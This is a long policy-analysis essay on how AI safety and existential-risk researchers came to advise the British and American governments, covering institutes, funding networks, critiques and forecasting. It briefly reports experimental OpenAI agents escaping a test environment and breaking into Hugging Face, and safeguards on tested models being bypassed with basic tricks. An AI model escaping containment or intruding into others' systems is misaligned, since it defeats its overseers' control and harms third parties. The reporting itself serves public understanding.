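Rose and colleagues also listed what the strategy lacked, including measurable targets and a commitment to regulate DNA orders. They could not tell whether any of the £1.5 billion a year that ministers advertised for it was new money. The programme has continued, and the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) records the opening of a vaccine factory and investment in a network of biosecurity centres.

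Claims of influence on AI policy are harder to check. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, and CLTR's supporters credited this to *Future Proof*, published three months earlier. The timing makes that plausible, but the promise didn't require anyone to spend money or change a rule.

### The rapid turn of 2023

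As late as March 2023 the government planned to leave AI to existing regulators. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to chair it. Hogarth had invested in AI companies and had recently called in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI". By September the taskforce was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its advisers included the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It also recruited the machine learning researchers Yarin Gal from Oxford and David Krueger from Cambridge.

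On 1 and 2 November Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, and leading companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

Haas's account of epistemic communities explains why ministers wanted specialist advice but not why they chose testing. One explanation is that evaluations gave policymakers something to measure. An official can commission a test and show a minister the result within weeks. A test also needs no act of Parliament and does not force a company to stop building. Before the taskforce existed, Nathan and Hyams had found that policymakers preferred achievable next steps. A senior AI policymaker told them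 it was hard to have a meaningful conversation "in very general terms". Testing turned "could AI destroy humanity?" into narrower questions, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen.

During the same months, critics accused the government of letting outside interests capture its AI policy. In September 2023 *Politico* reported that people with ties to effective altruism were shaping Sunak's plans and drawing attention away from harms AI was already doing. Just before the summit, more than 100 unions, charities and academics told him in a letter that the event was a missed opportunity, because the companies had seats while the workers and communities most affected did not.

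The critics were right that the circle was small. Cummings had once been the only person in Downing Street who read the rationalists, and now researchers from overlapping networks worked in a government department. But GCHQ's presence shows that security officials also wanted the work, and few people anywhere knew how to test such models. The critics' concern about legitimacy still stands, because even a competent, lawfully appointed adviser can come from a group that most of the affected public had no part in choosing.

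### Researchers as officials

The AI Safety Institute published its first results in May 2024, from tests of five models. Staff asked the models more than 600 expert-written questions about chemistry and biology, and several answered about as well as people with doctorates. The models managed hacking exercises meant for secondary-school pupils but struggled with university ones. Basic tricks got round the safeguards on all five. The institute did not name the models, so readers could not tell which company had done worst.

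Test results differ from a philosopher's estimate of the chance of extinction because another laboratory can run a similar test and may get a different answer, and tests of later models will show whether the trend continued. Like astronomers who track asteroids, the institute's staff can therefore build a record without waiting for a catastrophe. But a test measures what a model can do under certain conditions, not how likely anyone is to misuse it. If testers find no dangerous ability, they may just not have tried hard enough.

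Becoming officials also made the researchers dependent on companies and ministers. They needed companies to give them access to their models, and *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most of the leading ones had not yet done so before release. Access improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their launch. Unlike academics, the researchers also had to follow ministers' priorities. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the decision to drop bias.

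The institute has outlasted the government that created it. Six months after Labour won the July 2024 election, an official plan for economic growth through AI recommended keeping and expanding the institute, according to BCS's *AI Opportunities Action Plan a summary*. The institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 and was still publishing research on frontier models in late 2026. Much of its standing therefore comes from being useful to people who want more AI as well as to those who fear it.

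The institute's legal position was weaker than its technical one. It is not a regulator and has relied on companies to cooperate. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, written for a law firm, reports that CLTR warned in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis".

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a shared account of the science, the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Bengio chairs the report, the British institute has provided the secretariat, and about 100 experts contribute to each edition.

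A group of researchers drafts the International AI Safety Report. Outside reviewers and a panel nominated by about 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD then comment on the draft. The chair and the writers decide what to publish, and they make no policy recommendations. Where experts disagree, the report describes each position instead of averaging them. The 2025 edition, for example, said that some experts thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. Its advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts such warnings.

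The obvious model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the two bodies give governments very different roles.

| | IPCC assessments | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Governments involved | 195 members | About 30 countries with a nominee |
| Leadership | A bureau that member governments elect | One appointed chair |
| Final wording | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and writers decide |
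| Uncertainty | A fixed scale; "likely" means a chance of at least 66% | Mostly a description of the evidence and the disagreement |
| Frequency | Every six or seven years | Every year, with shorter updates |

A government that has approved each line of a climate summary cannot easily disown it later, but its diplomats have had the chance to soften it. No diplomat can strike out a sentence Bengio wants to keep, so his report can be finished faster and is more independent, but governments have less reason to feel bound by it. Its authority also depends more on one person. Bengio has campaigned publicly about the dangers of AI, and a sceptical official may discount the report for that, even though its writers include people who disagree with him. Most countries had no nominee, a problem similar to the one developing countries complained about in the early IPCC. In August 2025 the UN General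 Assembly decided to create its own 40-member scientific panel on AI, which gives those countries another way to take part.

### Contested values in expert advice

Before any of this happened, two members of the field, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of CSER, had made the most searching criticism of its legitimacy. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the field's basic definitions had a contested moral outlook built into them, so officials who took its advice also took on values they had not examined.

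Cremer and Kemp's main example is Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which covers anything that permanently stops intelligent life from reaching its potential, including a failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. This definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technical progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, and they doubt that most people would agree. Ord's later definition refers to the loss of humanity's "potential" and leaves people to work out what that potential is once they are safe. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can list the threats to a potential, or know when it is safe, before deciding what it consists of.

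They thought such values affected advice to the British government. Ord rated AI the largest existential risk of the next century, yet he recommended research to make advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. *Future Proof* gave ministers similar advice. This is a natural choice for someone who thinks a good future needs advanced technology, but someone who doesn't might first ask why anyone should build advanced AI.

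Cremer and Kemp also objected to who was giving the advice. Researchers were concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors paid for much of their work. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp feared that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify secrecy and emergency powers, as they had with nuclear weapons. They wanted citizens' assemblies to examine the field's recommendations. They also wanted researchers to study what could kill everyone separately from the ethical question of which future is best.

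The objection has less force against the advice Britain adopted on biosecurity. A person can want early detection of new pathogens without having any view about a technological utopia, and CSER's evidence to the Lords discussed global justice at some length. Many researchers have also called for a pause in AI development since 2023, so the field is now divided on that question. The worry about security looks better founded. When the institute was renamed in 2025, its emphasis moved from social harms to national security, as Cremer and Kemp had feared, and CLTR was soon asking for emergency powers. Such powers may well be necessary in an AI crisis, but Cremer and Kemp give a good reason for Parliament to debate their limits beforehand.

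### The cost-benefit reply

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley accept that democratic governments cannot base policy on longtermism. Strict longtermism, they say, would require people alive today to give up pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in extinction risk, and voters would refuse. They argue that the benefits to present citizens alone justify spending far more than governments now do on preventing catastrophes.

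They use the method American agencies apply to road safety. Agencies estimate from surveys, prices and wages how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, and derive from this the value of saving one life on average. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people. They suppose that a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters costs $400 billion over ten years and lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected number of American lives saved is then

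0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000.

At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, this is worth about $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit may come only after ten years, they discount it at 7% a year, the highest official rate. That leaves $646 billion, enough for the package to pass the cost-benefit test. With a 0.5-point reduction, which they think is more realistic, and less cautious official figures, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

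This answers the finance ministry's question about returns in the ministry's own terms, and Britain needs such an answer. The House of Lords committee found that the government had little incentive to spend on unlikely disasters, and ministers responded to the committee's proposed spending target by promising further work.

But the result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. On the cautious figures, the package does not pay for itself if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-point figure by asking readers to imagine many worlds like this one and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand. They base the size of the danger mainly on Ord's estimates, which imply a 1.85% chance of a global catastrophe per decade. To achieve the 0.1-point reduction, the package would have to remove about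 a twentieth of that risk, or more than half if the true risk is ten times smaller. Cremer and Kemp had criticised this kind of estimate, in which a personal judgement looks scientific because it is expressed as a number.

The estimates for pandemics have a firmer basis because they can draw on an event that has happened. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so it would be worth $32 billion a year to lower the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points, which is a fifth of the risk if one occurs every century. The British figures make a weaker case for spending. Rose and colleagues quote an official estimate that COVID-19 cost the government £376 billion. Spending £1.5 billion a year would therefore save the Treasury money only if it lowered the annual risk by 0.4 percentage points. That would be hard to achieve, although the calculation leaves out the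 value of the lives saved and the losses to everyone other than the government.

Some longtermist projects fail the test. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a refuge where a few people could survive and rebuild civilisation, which fails because it would save hardly anyone now alive. They think longtermists should try to persuade citizens that such projects are worth paying for, and that governments should fund them once citizens are willing to pay. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year. They also want longtermists to promise not to press governments, in public or in private, to go beyond what citizens will pay for, though outsiders have no way to check such a promise.

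The reply deals with how much to spend on safety, which is only part of Cremer and Kemp's complaint. It does not settle who should estimate the probabilities, or whether companies should keep building more powerful AI. Under a ban, people would lose medicines and wealth they might otherwise have had, and no market measures what they would give up to avoid a danger that experts cannot agree on. The calculation counts American lives, but an accident in an American or British laboratory could kill people in countries that had no say in the research or the precautions.

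## Washington: funded experts and the charge of hidden influence

British ministers brought AI safety researchers into government within a few months in 2023. By then, one philanthropic funder had spent four years paying for specialists who could advise the American government on AI. The funding gave officials technical help they badly lacked and won a hearing for researchers who feared an AI catastrophe. It also let those researchers' opponents claim, as they still do, that a few billionaires had quietly bought the government's experts.

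### Where the experts came from

The funder was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In January 2019 it gave $55 million to a new think tank at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its founder, Jason Matheny, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and in 2007 had published an article on reducing the risk of human extinction. Officials knew him better as a former head of the research agency that serves American intelligence. Helen Toner, one of his first colleagues at CSET, was later among the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman.

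Matheny joined the Biden White House in 2021 and the next year became chief executive of RAND, a think tank that has advised the military since the 1940s. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity.

The fellowships grew out of CSET's trouble with hiring. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped recruit its staff, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Open Philanthropy agreed to try a training programme for the technologists. The funder's own record, Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, puts the cost of the 2022 group at $2,869,940, including grants to some of the organisations that took fellows in. Zwetsloot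 then turned the programme into a separate charity, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

Horizon's fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, look for a suitable host, and then work for a year or two in a think tank, congressional office or federal agency. In 2023 Horizon paid most of them $105,000 a year. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The newspaper counted fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, the White House, and the departments of defence and commerce.

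### How a newcomer gets a hearing

Few Americans have heard of Open Philanthropy, and an official is far more likely to know RAND or Georgetown. A respected host could therefore plausibly give credibility to people whom nobody in government knows, but no experiment has compared how officials treat the same paper with and without RAND's name on it. Both parties' offices took Horizon fellows, which shows that the fellows were acceptable but is weaker evidence of trust, because each office was getting a skilled employee for free.

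The shortage of technical staff is easier to document. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and AI companies pay much more than the government. Zwetsloot had a reason to stress the shortage, but employers seem to have agreed with him once they had to pay the salaries themselves. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Some of those jobs may have been at think tanks that depend on the same funder.

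Specialists can then earn a reputation on ordinary problems. One Horizon fellow helped run the health department's programme for free COVID tests and masks. CSET's analysts studied the global production of advanced computer chips and recommended controls on the equipment used to make them, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of both to China. A year later Matheny told RAND's staff that their analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". The executive action was President Biden's AI order of 30 October 2023, which required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share safety test results.

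The same people moved from chips to the dangers of advanced models. But ChatGPT came out between the two decisions, and the demand it created for advice on AI could by itself explain the move. Better evidence would be an official saying that relying on these people's work on chips was the reason for listening to them about loss of control.

Existential risk also got less attention in Washington than the critics feared. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, counts 40 members of Congress (about 7%) who have publicly discussed human-level AI or losing control of it, up from a handful in early 2023. The essay estimates that roughly three of them would press for safety even if it hurt them somewhat politically.

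### Politico's investigations

In late 2023 Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for Politico, began a series on these networks, which *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles* lists. His October article documented where the fellows worked and who paid them. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was then preparing AI legislation with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each of those three senators had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. The fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the departments of homeland security, defence and state and for two committees that were drafting AI rules. A 1970 law allows non-profit organisations to pay the salaries of such staff.

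In December Politico reported on RAND's role in Biden's order. It also found that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were paying for AI fellows in Congress through a programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Effective altruism was therefore not the only source of outside money for congressional staff.

Politico went beyond these facts when it described a network pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. It attributed to critics the more serious charge that this would divert Congress from rules on present harms and so help the companies. Lazzaro (2023) was less cautious, writing in the Fortune column *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" is hard to defend, because the funder had advertised the fellowship and published the grant. But nobody could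 have learned from a senator's bill who paid the aide who worked on it.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets hosts decide what fellows work on, and turns away donors who seem to want a particular policy. He added that former employees of AI companies are sometimes their sharpest critics. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows doubted effective altruism, and the Examiner noted that some had published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments.

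This is a good answer to the claim that a funder gave the fellows instructions, but a weaker answer to a worry about selection. A funder does not need to instruct anyone if most applicants hear of the programme from people who already share the funder's priorities.

The plan that Senators Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published in May 2024 offers a rough test of how much the fellows achieved. Frazier (2024) observed in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the plan made headlines for its focus on innovation but also had a section on safeguarding against risks. The senators wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, and left most of the legislation on risk for committees to work out. Three of the four had employed a fellow, yet the plan gave the industry more of what it wanted than it gave those who feared catastrophe. Without the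 fellows, though, the section on risk might have been shorter or missing.

### When should funding lower trust?

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest, saying the AI industry was placing its people where they could write the rules for AI. Open Philanthropy had ties to two AI companies, though it was not one itself. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also had strong opinions about AI, and a funder's opinions can distort advice as much as its investments can, even if every adviser is honest.

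Suppose that an official thinks it equally likely that the country does or does not need a licensing law for AI. An analyst picked without regard to opinion recommends the law 80% of the time if the country needs it, and 20% of the time if it does not. The analyst's recommendation should raise the official's confidence in the law from 50 to 80%. Now suppose that a funder hires analysts who already worry about AI, and that they recommend the law 95% of the time when it is needed and 60% when it is not. Their recommendation should raise confidence only to

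0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%.

But if one of these worried analysts advises against the law, confidence should fall to about 11%, compared with 20% after the same advice from the neutral analyst. Funding should therefore lower trust most when the advice is what the funder hoped for and the official cannot check the reasoning. Funding matters little for a claim anyone can look up, such as how many factories make a certain machine.

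With disclosure, the official knows to use the 61% instead of the 80%, but doesn't recover the lost information. That requires an adviser whom someone else selected, or evidence open to inspection. Ten think tanks with the same donor also provide less independent confirmation than ten with different donors. And disclosure is often incomplete. For example, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation has passed millions of dollars more to Horizon, but it distributes money on behalf of its clients, so its name doesn't identify the original donor.

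Advisers can also hide what they believe. CeSIA's head found that almost all the think tanks whose members talked freely about existential risk in private obscured it in public. About ten organisations, most of which had signed an appeal for international limits on AI, sent an official consultation a joint text that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. They feared that officials would stop reading if it did. CeSIA declined to sign, but it had removed its own website's page on risks, which its head now considers a mistake.

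The essay argues for more spending on the kind of advocacy CeSIA does, as its author admits, but it supports the critics on an important point. Officials interviewed by Nathan and Hyams had recommended milder words than "existential risk". Choosing words for an audience is normal in politics, but an official who later learns what an adviser was really worried about has reason to doubt the adviser's earlier advice too, and publishing a list of grants does not prevent that.

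Conflicts over money have sharpened since 2023. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026).

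If Berger is right, much of the money for checking AI companies will come from people who got rich from owning shares in them. The danger would then be that the checks are too lenient, whereas critics of the fellowships had mostly complained of exaggerated fear. Donors could reduce this danger by selling their shares before funding any checks, or by letting people with no stake in the companies choose the investigators.

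### The community as outsiders studied it

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy examined how people in these networks come to share their beliefs. Their 2024 paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, analyses four ways this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one epistemic community, which they defined as a group with clear shared values and methods of producing knowledge. This definition is looser than Haas's because it does not require members to give way to contrary evidence.

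The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI, and chooses a career reducing those dangers. She builds language models at a technology company and spends her evenings reading safety research on the forums that first interested her in the subject. Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other in this way. Members then move into companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to influence public debate.

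Shared donors also hold the community together. Ahmed and colleagues describe how grants from the FTX Future Fund in 2022 strengthened the community's organisations and extended their reach. A prize gives a funder a more direct way to influence what people write about. Open Philanthropy, for example, offered $225,000 in 2023 for essays on the risks of AI, and its own panel chose the winners. The contest asked for arguments that might change the funder's mind, which most donors don't do, but entrants still had to address the questions the funder cared about and persuade its judges.

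Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, summarises the Princeton work as an ethnography, a study based on close observation of a group. He uses it to describe close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation and risk thinking alike. If members trust a claim because a respected colleague made it, their agreement gives an outsider little extra reason to believe it.

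Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out parallel communities, such as AI ethics researchers who study present harms, so their work cannot show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields with a few large donors. A tight network also does not make its members wrong. The atomic scientists of 1945 all knew one another and shared an employer, and they were right about how soon the Soviet Union would have the bomb.

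The field has also moved partly into ordinary academic publishing. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 in the conferences and journals it examined, 97% of them in venues for machine learning and language research. Reviewers outside the safety community presumably read many of these papers. But 72% covered just three subjects: how models work inside, how to attack them, and how to train them to behave. Hardly any dealt with the catastrophes that researchers describe to Congress, so reviewers have scrutinized the field's engineering far more than its most alarming claims.

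Navaie looked for outside checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, audit or attack on its central claim. He coded the papers alone, and a sample this small is consistent with as many as 28% of alignment papers citing such a check. Even 28% would be low for research that governments use to judge whether a technology is safe.

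### From insiders to "doomers"

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, ending the policy RAND had taken part in. His AI adviser, the investor David Sacks, called people who warned of catastrophe "doomers". That October he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would hurt its smaller rivals. The White House no longer wanted the expertise of RAND's researchers, though they knew as much about AI as they had a year earlier.

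The specialists kept some access through Republicans who worried about China. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana hosted a Horizon fellow and in 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it. The Senate added the act to its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law in December, the same month Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip to China. Export controls had succeeded under Biden, when defence officials also wanted them, but weakened once Trump preferred the sales.

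Attacks on the funders grew in 2026. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. It also counted $611 million for candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations, and said that 99.8% of the candidates were Democrats. The *New York Post* used these figures in an article on "doomers", and a technology blogger called the article deceptive in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The totals are a poor guide to spending on AI because Coefficient Giving has spent much of its money on global health. The $611 million also combines research grants with campaign donations, which hides how much went to politicians.

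In October, a student newspaper at Stanford published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which alleged that a premeditated campaign was behind that summer's calls to slow AI down and had made use of a researcher's resignation in September. Wang linked two non-profits that had helped AI company employees organise an open letter to effective altruism through two of their leaders. One had worked for Longview Philanthropy, had an account on the EA Forum and had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016. The other had worked for the Roots of Progress Institute, which Wang counts as a link to effective altruism even though it exists to promote technological progress.

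Links like these show that people moved in the same circles and sometimes shared donors. They are weak evidence of a plan, because people who agree about AI would often know each other anyway. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) makes a different argument from association, reviewing abuse and racist ideas in the rationalist community's past and arguing that this history matters now that the community's alumni are asking for the public's trust. The history may be relevant to whether those people should hold power, but it has no bearing on what a model does in a test.

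The accusations of 2023 and 2026 are also hard to reconcile. The critics in Politico's 2023 reporting feared that the network would protect AI companies from regulation, but by 2026 the network's opponents were accusing it of trying to strangle the industry. Sacks's version avoids the contradiction, since heavy regulation could hurt the industry and still help one large company. Anthropic does have an interest in such regulation. But several of its biggest competitors would benefit from the same rules, and some of their executives were paying to defeat such rules.

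Those executives worked mainly through Leading the Future, a political committee opposed to AI regulation. An opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive website, reported that the committee had raised $140 million for the 2026 midterm elections from executives at OpenAI, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its opponent, Public First, supports safety rules and, according to Wang, is mostly funded by Anthropic. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the news site Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests. Transformer's publisher has received money from Coefficient Giving.

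### Incidents, an accord and three bills

OpenAI's runaway agents influenced Congress more in the summer of 2026 than any think tank is known to have done. Two days after the company disclosed their break-in at Hugging Face, Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Lieu cited the incident as the reason in his press release. This fits Haas's account of crises, since the experts had proposals ready and lawmakers now had a concrete accident to point to, which the researchers had lacked for years.

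The White House also responded. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary.

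Safety researchers had long asked for outside evaluation, and the accord adopted a weak form of it. This does not show that the administration had come to trust the researchers. Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". When Amodei proposed binding rules in November, Sacks dismissed them as regulatory capture. A run of alarming accidents is enough to explain why a government hostile to "doomers" would want auditors, and companies in other industries already accept outside audits.

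Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Few organisations have the skill to audit the most advanced models, and some of them, including Redwood, depend on funding from Coefficient Giving. The dispute about funded experts is therefore likely to extend to the audits.

Members of Congress had meanwhile drafted stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in Transformer, lists three major proposals as of 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act with one Republican supporter. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Paying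 evaluators with public money would answer part of the complaint about private funding, but the government would still have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists. None had become law, and each would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

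## Published forecasts and measurements of AI progress

An official who distrusts an adviser's donors can still check whether the adviser's predictions came true, and so can people who dislike longtermism or have never heard of it. Several groups that worry about AI publish dated forecasts, and the non-profit METR regularly publishes measurements of what AI models can do. But researchers can build a track record only on things that happen soon, such as test scores and company revenues, whereas officials have to judge a warning about human extinction.

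### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives one event a 90% chance and it happens, and gives another a 20% chance and it does not. The scores are

(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04,

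for an average of 0.025. Someone who said 50% both times would average 0.25. That person is perfectly calibrated, because half of the events happened, but an official would learn nothing from the forecasts. A good Brier score requires calibration and also an ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Two forecasts are far too few to show either, since the first forecaster may just have been lucky.

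### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists, mostly in fields such as AI, nuclear war, biology and climate. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with teammates from their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers hoped the two groups would converge, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the groups did not.

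Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that the median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Haas had observed that governments tend to settle such disagreements among experts on political grounds.

By 2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

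| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On climate technology, however, specialists did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress rapidly. Their better forecasts of AI progress therefore may not make their estimate of extinction more trustworthy.

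The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The typical participant did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and their views on existential risk. This makes sense because an extinction estimate combines the chance of very powerful AI with the chance that such AI would kill everyone. A superforecaster who puts the first at 75% and the second at 0.5% arrives at about 0.38%. If rapid progress persuades this person that powerful AI is certain, the estimate rises only to 0.5%. The disagreement with the specialists is mostly about the second number, which benchmark scores don't measure.

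Waiting will not settle whether the 3% or the 0.38% forecast was better. If humanity reaches 2100, both will have excellent Brier scores, 0.0009 for the 3% forecast and about 0.00001 for the 0.38% forecast. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including some on AI's effects on the economy, but those too are mostly about the speed of progress.

### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), measuring task length by how long a human expert needs. It does not rely on anyone's estimate of a probability.

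METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes b about 0.8. On the same curve, it would have about a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

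People often misread the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work alone. The tasks are mostly in software and have clear success criteria, and the people METR times lack the background knowledge an employee would have, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any job for a day.

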